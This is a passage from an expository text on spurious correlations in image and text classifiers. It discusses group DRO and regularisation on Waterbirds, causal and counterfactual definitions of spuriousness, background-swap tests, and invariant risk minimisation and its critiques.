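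Group DRO with the same settings raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, but the paper describes this as no improvement. That description fits the results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where both methods scored 41.1%, but not the Waterbirds results in the same table. Group DRO scored far higher than 76.9% once Sagawa, Koh and colleagues stopped the network from fitting its training pictures perfectly.

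The last row uses the settings with the best worst-group validation accuracy from a search over several penalty strengths and numbers of epochs. The search also included upweighting, which draws training pictures equally often from each group and keeps those proportions fixed. Upweighting reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy and 95.1% average accuracy. Most of the improvement over standard training on Waterbirds therefore came from giving the minority groups more weight, and only 3.4 points came from adapting the weights during training. The reported standard deviations, 1.3 points for upweighting and 1.1 for group DRO, match the sampling error for a test group of 642 pictures. They don't include variation between training runs, so group DRO's advantage over upweighting is less certain than these figures imply.

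Adaptive weights made a much bigger difference in a text task. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never", which is correlated with contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with upweighting, 66.4% with standard training and 77.7% with group DRO. Upweighting gives the groups equal weight, which seems to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist.

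### Why regularisation mattered

Regularisation is any measure that limits how closely a network fits its training data. The first row of the table shows the results when it is too weak. After 300 epochs, both networks classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Their training losses were close to zero on every group, so the average loss and the highest group loss were both about as low as they could be. Neither objective can then be used to tell networks apart, and group DRO has no high-loss group left to correct.

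A network can fit the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning what such birds look like. It can classify most pictures by their background and memorise the exceptions, for example by details that occur in only one picture. This fails on new pictures of waterbirds on land, so the gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the rare groups than for the common ones.

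Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tried two kinds of regularisation: stopping training after a single epoch, and strengthening the ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters. For Waterbirds, they raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0. Neither standard training nor group DRO could then fit every training picture, and the pictures each network got wrong depended on its training objective. With standard training, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training set and from 60.0% to 21.3% on the test set. With group DRO, it was 97.5% on the training set and 84.6% on the test set. Regularisation therefore improved worst-group performance for group DRO but reduced it for standard training.

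Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy under group DRO, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Group adjustment corrects for this by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g} \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here n_g is the number of training pictures in group g, and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training therefore has to reduce the actual loss on waterbirds on land further before another group becomes the worst. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the correction was too large and the model did worse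 on the larger groups.

In their 2020 follow-up, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues changed the size of the model instead of the penalty. For Waterbirds they trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed image network, varied the number of features it could use from 1 to 10,000, and gave every group equal total weight in training. The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 features, which couldn't fit all its training images. Among models large enough to fit them all, the lowest was 42.4%. Larger models had better average accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that would have chosen a model with a higher worst-group error.

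They then repeated the experiment on artificial data, where they could remove the spurious feature or make the groups equal in size. Either change stopped large models from doing worse on the worst group, which is good evidence that model size alone was not the cause. Discarding most of the majority pictures also worked much better for large models than giving the minority pictures more weight. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 pictures would leave only 224, or 4.7% of the training set, but a network that used the background would then have to memorise half of them.

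### How researchers use these baselines now

Group DRO is still a standard baseline for new methods, and some of them build on it. Park and colleagues add further terms to a worst-group loss, while Qiao and colleagues use group DRO's changing group weights to weight images that have no group label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) lists group DRO among the standard methods that need group annotations. Its own method trains on edited images, such as birds with a replaced background, and beats the group-label methods on Waterbirds when the edits can be selected from a library of the benchmark's own edits.

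Papers compare new methods against different group DRO figures for Waterbirds. Garg and colleagues did not retrain group DRO. They list 90.7% and cite the 2019 paper, whose main tables give 90.5% and 91.4%. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) cites the same paper for 86.0%, the result after one epoch. The background-swapping paper reports 82.2% from its own training runs, but their stopping point was chosen by plain validation accuracy, so a lower worst-group score is not surprising.

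Park and colleagues take their baseline figure of 78.6% from a later benchmark. Their method scores 91.2%, 12.6 points above that baseline but 0.2 points below the tuned group DRO result from 2019.

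## Spurious as not causing the label

Group DRO leaves the choice of groups to the developer, who therefore needs a reason from outside the algorithm to treat the background as the problem. One such reason is that the background does not cause the label, since water behind a bird does not make it a waterbird.

### What statisticians mean by spurious

The statistician Karl Pearson wrote about spurious correlation in 1897. In the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes Pearson's observation that mixing different groups can create a correlation that none of them has on its own. Suppose that 90% of the birds in a coastal photo collection are waterbirds and 90% of the backgrounds are water, while both figures are 10% in an inland collection of the same size. Within each collection, bird type and background are not associated. When the two collections are pooled,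 82% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 18% of the birds on land.

The place where the photographers worked is a common cause of both variables. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, traces this idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that if two variables are dependent, some third variable causes both and makes them independent once its value is known. The third variable may be one of the two, which covers the case where one causes the other. Here, once we know which collection a photograph came from, the water gives no further information about the bird.

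Chance can also produce a spurious correlation. Moneda's example is the correlation between American spending on science and the number of suicides. The statistician Udny Yule called such a correlation "simply a fluke" in 1926 and expected it to disappear over a longer period. More data does not remove a correlation produced by a common cause, so the two kinds need different remedies.

Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that the problem of spurious correlation requires a precise definition of causality. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, likewise lists spurious correlation among the concepts that nobody can define from a joint distribution alone. The distribution describes how often things occur together, but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x by intervention. The Waterbirds training counts show how much this can matter:

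$$P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{water}) = \frac{1057}{1241} = 85.2\%$$

$$P(\text{waterbird} \mid do(\text{water})) = \frac{1113}{4795} = 23.2\%$$

The first figure is the share of waterbirds among the birds that Sagawa and colleagues placed on water. The second is what that share would be if somebody moved every bird onto water, which wouldn't change any bird's species. Moving every bird onto land would also give 23.2%, although only 1.6% of the training birds on land are waterbirds.

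The main attraction of the causal view is that it gives a reason to distrust the background however strong the correlation is. Even if every gull in a collection were photographed at sea, moving one to a forest would not make it a landbird.

Moneda also gives Pearl's formal definition for variables with a known order in time. X and Y are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context S, X comes before Y, and there is a variable Z such that

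$$Z \perp Y \mid S \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z \not\perp X \mid S$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed. For example, ice cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather. A discount on ice cream changes its sales, so if sales caused crime, the discount should be associated with crime too. If the discount is not associated with crime, the association between sales and crime is spurious. The definition uses only statistical dependence, but the inference needs a causal assumption, usually called faithfulness, which rules out effects that exactly cancel.

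### Why the bill needs a separate argument

If "spurious" simply meant "does not cause the label", a bird's bill would be as spurious as the water behind it. The Waterbirds label comes from a list of species, which no change to the pixels alters. A gull is therefore still labeled a waterbird if the photograph is edited to give it a sparrow's bill, just as it is if the gull is moved to a forest.

The causal link between a wild bird and its background also runs from the bird to the background. A duck has webbed feet and is often on water because it is a duck. The statistical definition was meant for associations that arise by chance or from a common cause, so it does not quite fit this case. The causal view needs a further criterion to distinguish webbed feet from a water background.

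Singla and Feizi (2021) ran into this problem in *Salient Imagenet* when they asked crowd workers to identify spurious features. They first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. Singla and Feizi then defined *core attributes* as the visual features that are always part of the object's definition, and redefined *spurious attributes* as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid".

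They also give a formal version, a graph with three variables: the label L, the core features C and the spurious features S. It has one condition:

$$L \perp S \mid C$$

Once the core features are known, the spurious features give no more information about the label. Singla and Feizi connect this to Reichenbach's principle, with the core features as the common cause of the label and the spurious features. In Waterbirds, the condition holds if the core features identify the species, since the species determines the label. It need not hold for the part of the core features that a network recognises. In the first example of two cues, a network that was right about the bird 90% of the time could still gain accuracy from the background.

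Singla and Feizi say that even the formal definition is incomplete, because real images may have confounding factors that the graph leaves out. Their study relied on the workers' judgement of what belongs to an object, so it did not need the definition.

### How crowd workers judged the features

The study started from a ResNet-50 already trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Earlier work had found that single neurons near the output of such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. For each class, Singla and Feizi ranked the neurons by their average contribution to the class score (mean activation multiplied by the neuron's weight for that class) and kept the top five.

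Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the five pictures that most activated a neuron, heatmaps marking the relevant regions, and altered versions of the pictures that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. They also saw a definition of the class and three sample photographs. Five workers judged whether each highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and their majority answer was used.

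The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features, drawn from 232 ImageNet classes, to be spurious. These 160 belonged to 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five features were spurious. These figures are not an estimate of how common spurious features are across ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which networks had especially high or low accuracy. Spurious features were also more frequent among those ranked fourth and fifth for their class than among those ranked higher, so examining more neurons per class would probably have found more.

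To test other networks, Singla and Feizi took, for each neuron, the 65 of the class's training pictures that activated it most, and added random noise to the highlighted regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Noise on background regions also reduced accuracy for other birds that live near water, by 21.5 points for oystercatchers, 20.0 for albatrosses and only 4.6 for black swans.

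These are ordinary photographs, so the drake result is good evidence that a network can depend on water even when the birds weren't pasted onto it. It is weaker evidence about how the network would classify a drake in a forest, because the images still show water after noise is added. The method also depends on heatmaps, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss attributes with no particular location in the image, such as gender, the spurious attribute in CelebA.

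The definition works best when a class names a thing with a clear outline. Some of the spurious regions that Singla and Feizi display come from the class "lakeside", which names a place. It is hard to say which part of a lakeside is the object and which part only occurs with it.

### What the classifier would have answered

A different causal definition avoids the question of what makes something a waterbird. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask whether the attribute affects the classifier's output. Let X(a) be the picture as it would have been if the attribute had the value a and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to the attribute if

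$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all values } a, a'$$

except in cases that have probability zero. For Waterbirds, this means that f must give the same output for a bird on land as for the same bird on water. It may still be wrong. A network that always answers "landbird" is perfectly invariant.

The definition makes the requirement precise, but the developer still has to choose the attribute. Veitch and colleagues accept this, and say that each analyst has to judge whether a dependence counts as spurious for each use.

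The input can be divided into three parts by their causal relations to the label and the attribute. In a photograph of a wading bird, the attribute is the background, which does not affect the shape of the bill. The ripples in the distance depend on the attribute but have no causal link to the label. The visible part of the legs depends on both, because the species determines how long the legs are and the water hides some of them. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the input that the attribute does not affect, written X_A^⊥, so it has to ignore the visible length of the legs even where using it would help predict the label.

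### Labels that cause pictures and pictures that cause labels

Developers usually cannot observe the same scene with a different attribute, so Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. The signs depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. A film critic's opinion causes the text of the review, so a classifier that predicts the star rating from the text predicts cause from effect, which Veitch and colleagues call the anti-causal direction. When the label is whether readers voted a product review helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading it.

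The source of the association also matters. In *confounding*, an unobserved common cause affects both the label and the attribute. In *selection*, an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both. For example, a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews might include only excellent horror films but most romantic comedies, which would create an association between genre and rating.

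The table gives their theorem, with A for the attribute and Y for the label.

| Causal direction | Further conditions | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | None | $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$ |
| Input causes label | Y and A are not subject to selection, but may be confounded | $f(X) \perp A$ |
| Input causes label | The association is purely spurious, and Y and A are not confounded, but may be subject to selection | $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$ |

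An association is *purely spurious* here if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_A^{\perp},\, A$$

Once we know the attribute and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the kind of bird, so the label came first and the image depended on it. This matches the first row. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), which uses a version of the Waterbirds task, also treats the conditional independence as the one that fits its causal graph.

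Choosing the wrong row can penalise the classifier that the developer wants. The network from the earlier tables that uses only the bird is right 90% of the time on any background. On both backgrounds, it labels 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds "waterbird", so it satisfies the condition in the first row. But over the whole training set, it answers "waterbird" for 78% of the pictures with water and 11% of those with land, because most of the birds on water are waterbirds. It therefore fails the condition in the second row, even though it ignores the background.

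Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments on text. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the classifier's outputs move away from one of the two independence conditions. In one test, they changed the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews to carry a meaningless signal that was correlated with the rating. They then switched the signal in each review and counted how often the predicted rating changed. At best, 1.4% of predictions changed with the penalty that matched the causal direction and 2.8% with the other penalty, which also reduced accuracy. In a test with real product categories, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the attribute than no penalty did.

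They also tested MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are correlated with the contradiction label. Its annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy and the unconditional one did not.

The theory also guarantees that, if the label causes the input, the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on other data with the same causal structure and the same proportion of each label. This holds however strong the association between label and attribute is in the new data. The classifier also has the lowest worst-case loss of all classifiers across such data if the association is purely spurious and every attribute value occurs with more than one label. Waterbirds meets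 the second condition, but the version with every training bird on its usual background does not.

### Equal accuracy without invariance

The independence conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how wide the gap between the conditions and invariance can be, using an example with only two binary variables. The table applies this example to two imaginary networks that classify waterbirds.

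| How the network classifies the bird | Share of birds, network 1 | Share of birds, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly on both backgrounds | 50% | 0% |
| Wrongly on both backgrounds | 50% | 0% |
| Correctly on water only | 0% | 50% |
| Correctly on land only | 0% | 50% |

Both networks correctly classify half of the waterbirds on water and half of those on land. If the same is true of landbirds, both satisfy f(X) ⊥ A | Y. But moving a bird to the other background never changes network 1's output and always changes network 2's. Testing on more ordinary pictures could not distinguish the networks, because each bird appears on only one background.

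Let p be the share of birds that a network gets wrong on each background, and λ the share that it gets wrong on both. The share whose output stays the same when the background changes is then

$$1 - 2p + 2\lambda$$

The independence condition requires p to be the same on both backgrounds but does not restrict λ, which can be as high as p. Only λ = p gives full invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum degree of invariance. When the variables take a finite number of values, the invariant models have zero volume within the set of models that satisfy the conditions.

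But higher accuracy narrows the gap. If p is 10%, the formula gives at least 80%, so at most a fifth of the birds can change label when they move. The best group DRO network from 2019 was at least 91.4% accurate on every Waterbirds group, which limits the share to about 17% in either class. Fawkes and Evans's result is therefore most worrying for classifiers with mediocre accuracy, and for developers who check only that the groups score equally.

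They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every input, an invariant function must always give the same output. In a natural photograph, the setting changes the light on the bird, its pose and how much of it is visible. Requiring exact invariance may therefore leave very little information for a classifier to use, and a developer would have to accept outputs that change rarely or slightly with the setting.

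### One bird on two backgrounds

Veitch and colleagues say that researchers cannot check counterfactual invariance directly because they never observe the counterfactual data. Waterbirds is an exception because its masks let researchers put each bird on a second background and compare a network's outputs for the two images. This comparison would distinguish network 1 from network 2.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes one way to build the pairs, which is to replace the background with one of the opposite type while keeping the bird's position, size, appearance and outline. The new background comes from the same split (training, validation or test) as the original image and is chosen without regard to the kind of bird. Since the bird's pixels stay the same, any difference between the two outputs must come from the new background or from how the bird's edge meets it.

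Comparing different birds is easier but less informative. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) divides the Waterbirds test set into 2,897 images with the usual pairing of bird and background and 2,897 with the opposite one. A gap in accuracy between the two halves would show that the background matters on average. Networks 1 and 2 would both score 50% on each half, so this comparison would not distinguish them.

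Water backgrounds differ from one another, which complicates even a paired test. If the output changes when a lake replaces a forest, the cause may be the water or the colours and clutter of that particular lake. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) addresses this with control swaps, which replace one water scene with another or one land scene with another. The experiment used 23,176 composites and several models that match pictures with text. It measured how much each swap changed the margin, which is the lead of the originally predicted class over the other one.

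Under the same test protocol, changing the type of background moved the margin 1.67 times as much as a control swap for the OpenAI model, 1.56 times for the LAION model and 1.39 times for SigLIP. In all 12 comparisons of model, protocol and group, moving birds from an unusual background to their usual type raised accuracy, and the opposite move lowered it. These models are clearly not invariant to background type, but the ratios also mean that much of the change comes from replacing one scene with another, whatever its type. The paper warns that differences between scenes and traces of the pasting limit a causal interpretation.

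### Unknown graphs and human labels

The causal structure of Waterbirds is known because a script produced the pictures, but this is rarely true of natural photographs. A gull's species affects where it lives, photographers choose places and light, and whoever assembles the dataset keeps some pictures and rejects others. As Pearl points out, causal assumptions cannot be verified without experimental control, however much data there is.

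Part of this uncertainty is harmless. If the label causes the picture, the condition in the first row of the theorem holds whether there is confounding, selection or both. Veitch and colleagues also don't have to name every hidden variable, because they only need to know how each part of the input relates to the label and the attribute. But if the picture causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, neither of the other rows applies, and the theorem gives no condition to test.

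The direction of causation between image and label is often unclear because people supply the labels. A pneumonia label may record the patient's illness, which causes the shadows on the X-ray. It may instead record a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, in which case the shadows cause the label. Two datasets with the same kind of images and the same labels can therefore need different conditions. The direction depends on how the annotators worked, as it did for the sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

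Annotators can also use the background. If someone labels a distant white speck "gull" because it is over the sea, the sea helped cause the label, so by a strict causal standard it is not spurious. A defender of the causal view can reply that the developer wants to predict the species, and that the label is only a fallible record of it. This is a good reply, but it requires judging the classifier against something the dataset does not contain. Waterbirds avoids the problem for its pasted backgrounds because the birds were labeled before they were placed on them.

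A stronger reply is that testing a classifier does not require the full graph. Researchers can edit a photograph and run the classifier again, even though they cannot change how the photograph came about, and this is the kind of experimental control that Pearl asks for. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* shows that separating birds from backgrounds can take little manual work, since its detector learned from 287 hand-drawn masks. Swapping the background measures its effect on the classifier's output. The developer still has to assume that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, which is safe for a gull moved to a forest but false for a picture labeled "lakeside" once the lake is removed.

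Edits are less convincing when the object and its setting change together. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in usual and unusual settings, for tasks such as telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. In the training pictures, each kind of animal appears in only one setting, and most test pictures reverse the pairing. The photographs are unedited, so they have no pasted edges, but the two settings also contain different individual animals. Ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so a bird on snow and a bird on grass may differ in plumage as well as background.

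The season is then a common cause of the background and a core feature. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, which assumes that the part of the input unaffected by the attribute is also statistically independent of it. When that assumption fails, their penalties discard more information than necessary. A classifier trained with them to ignore snow could also become less able to use white feathers.

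## Spurious as unstable from one dataset to another

On the stability view, a correlation is spurious if it is likely to change between the training data and the data people will use the classifier on. Arjovsky and colleagues define it this way in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, similarly describes spurious features as ones that help prediction in training but are unreliable afterwards. The stability view distinguishes a duck's webbed feet from the water behind it, which the causal view could not do on its own. A duck has webbed feet wherever someone photographs it, but how often it has water behind it depends on the place, the season and the photographer.

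### The case for stability

The main argument for this view is practical, since relying on the background lowers accuracy only where the background stops predicting the label. If the background predicted the label equally well everywhere people used the classifier, relying on it would do no harm, regardless of what causes the correlation. Developers with data from more than one source can also check whether the correlation changes by counting how often each background appears with each label.

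We can check whether a correlation is stable across datasets without a causal graph, which is an advantage with images. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things in front of the camera, not between the pixels, so a causal graph of the observed variables would mean little. They compare this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. It is hard to say which of these causes which, but the law holds from one experiment to the next, which is enough for prediction.

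In Waterbirds, the relation between background and label changes sharply between the training and test sets. Of the birds shown on water, 85.2% are waterbirds in the training set, but only 22.2% (642 of 2,897) are in the test set.

The table adds three comparisons. The last row shows the imaginary network from earlier sections that relies only on the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background.

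| Birds counted | Waterbirds in training | Waterbirds in test |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on water | 85.2% | 22.2% |
| Birds on land | 1.6% | 22.2% |
| Gulls, ducks and other species on the waterbird list | 100% | 100% |
| Birds that the bird-only network calls waterbirds | 73.1% | 71.9% |

A bird's species fixes its label in both sets, so the relation between them cannot change. The relation for the imperfect network changes by about one percentage point, because waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training pictures and 22.2% of the test pictures. If waterbirds made up half of a new collection, the last figure would be 90%. A cue from the bird itself is therefore fully stable only if it is perfect or the mix of labels stays the same.

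Sagawa and colleagues chose both ratios, so the fall from 85.2% to 22.2% is not evidence of how stable the correlation is in nature. To show that a correlation is unstable in practice, researchers need data from several real sources, such as the hospital systems in the pneumonia study.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in 2019, is a training method based on the stability view. It builds on an earlier technique, invariant causal prediction. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes the earlier technique as assuming that some aspects of the data vary across the training set while the causal mechanisms stay constant.

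Developers usually shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys information about which correlations are stable. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's makers mixed them so that the training and test sets would be alike. IRM instead keeps the data in separate environments, each collected under one condition.

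The method splits a network into two parts. The first, Φ, turns a picture x into a representation, which is a set of features, and the second, w, turns those features into a prediction. Let R^e be the expected loss in environment e. The representation Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments ℰ if a single w is the best possible choice in all of them:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

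For the usual losses, this means that the same features must imply the same probability of each label in every environment where they occur. Counterfactual invariance instead concerns whether the output changes when the background of a single picture is changed.

Suppose two environments each contain half waterbirds and half landbirds, and the usual pairing of bird and background holds for 80% of the pictures in one and 90% in the other. If Φ keeps only the background, the best w gives the label usually paired with that background a probability of 0.80 in the first environment and 0.90 in the second, so no single w is best in both. If Φ keeps only the bird, and recognises it correctly 90% of the time, the best w gives the label of the recognised bird a probability of 0.90 in both environments, so the same w is best in both.

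A representation that discards the whole picture is also invariant here, because the best guess is then 0.50 in both environments. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss on the training environments:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

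This is hard to compute, because checking each candidate Φ means solving another minimisation problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and called the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here Φ is the whole network, w is a single number fixed at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how the loss in an environment would change if all the network's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If making the network more or less confident on all inputs would lower the loss in that environment, the gradient is not zero and the penalty applies.

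In the example, a network trained on the pooled pictures using only the background would give the usual label a probability of 0.85, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. With the logarithmic loss, the two gradients are +0.087 and −0.087. They cancel in the pooled data, so standard training does not correct the network, but their squares do not cancel. The network that uses only the bird has a gradient of zero in both environments.

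### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, with a different error rate in each environment. The table shows how often each cue gives the correct label.

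| Cue | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The label noise makes the task hard because it makes colour a better cue than shape in both training environments, while colour points to the wrong label in 90% of the test pictures. Without the noise, a network could reach 100% accuracy from the shape and would gain nothing from the colour.

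Over ten runs, standard training averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where guessing would give 50%. IRM averaged 70.8% and 66.9%. No predictor that ignores colour can be expected to score above 75%, and a network trained in the standard way on greyscale versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the test environment. IRM thus closed most of the gap, although its training did not identify colour as the spurious attribute.

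The amount of label noise and the choice of settings both favoured IRM in this experiment. Creager varied the noise and found that standard training performs well when it is below 10%, because shape is then the better cue. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues picked the IRM settings that gave the best results when the test environment was included in the comparison, but chose the settings for standard training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss. But when they chose among its networks using only the training environments, as a developer would have to, the chosen network had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

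### The objections

The most serious theoretical objection is that the penalty does not enforce the definition. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and worked out the solutions exactly. In their counterexample, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives the losses, which are half the squared error.

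| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRM as defined ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment, but IRMv1 relies on colour even more than standard training does. IRMv1's penalty tests only whether scaling all the outputs together would lower the loss, so a predictor can pass while being too confident about some pictures and not confident enough about others. The IRMv1 predictor also passes in the test environment, so more environments of the same kind would not have ruled it out.

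The counterexample is limited. The first three predictors differ only in confidence; they are equally accurate because they all follow the shape when shape and colour disagree. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images built this way, IRMv1 and standard training had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

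Even exact IRM can make the wrong choice when several predictors are invariant, because it picks the one with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which that predictor has a higher loss elsewhere, though by at most 0.03 on a loss of 0.47. Random variation between samples is a bigger practical problem. When they changed the rates in three training environments by half a percentage point or less, only the predictor that always outputs zero still met the penalty's condition exactly. Developers therefore need a moderate λ, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

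They also describe an example by Rosenfeld and colleagues in which a predictor nearly matches true IRM on the training environments but does no better than standard training on distant ones. The example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can deteriorate dramatically when the spurious correlation in training is strong.

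IRM also showed little or no advantage in experiments beyond the original task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on another set of coloured digits, defined the environments in two ways, and found no improvement over standard training with either. Kamath and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later found standard training to be as good as any method at generalising to new environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises a study of sentence pairs in which IRM gained little, and adds that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how strong and common the spurious correlation is.

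Researchers still study IRM, mostly as a baseline, though its definition of invariance has held up better than the algorithm. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) compares a new method with IRM, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) examines how well IRM works against different shortcuts in text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers it alongside risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in loss between environments. It also notes that, in large benchmark studies, the choice of model, the coverage of the data and equal tuning budgets mattered as much as which of these methods was used.

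### Why environments are not groups

The groups in Waterbirds don't work as environments, because every picture in a group g = (y, a) has the same label. Among waterbirds on land, for example, the chance that a picture shows a waterbird is 100% whatever its features, so there is no relation between features and label to compare across groups.

The definition of invariance gives the wrong requirement when applied to groups. The best classifier for the two groups of landbirds always answers "landbird", and the best for the other two always answers "waterbird". A single classifier w can be best for all four groups only if the network gets every picture right with complete confidence. A network that has memorised the training set meets this requirement, but the network that uses only the bird does not.

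*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) lists Waterbirds with two environments and two classes, which makes each background an environment. Both labels occur in each environment, but in very different proportions. When the network that uses only the bird answers "waterbird" in training, it is right 98.1% of the time on water and 12.6% on land. The best w therefore differs between backgrounds, and IRM would penalise the network that the developer wants. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance of interest in this way.

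Useful environments for IRM would have the same share of waterbirds but different rates of the usual pairing, as in the example with 80% and 90%. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) imposes a similar requirement when inferring environments, using a term that keeps them independent of the label. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) studies methods that split the training data into groups for this purpose, and finds that without further assumptions, the stable relation may not hold within each group.

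Group DRO needs the opposite. It compares losses rather than relations, so it works with groups in which the label never varies. It would not work well with the two Colored MNIST environments, because in every mixture of them colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time, which is more often than shape does. Mixtures of groups, by contrast, can reverse the correlation. The literature often blurs the distinction between environments and groups. Creager, for example, feeds inferred environments into group DRO as if they were groups.

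### An attribute that is "non-predictive"

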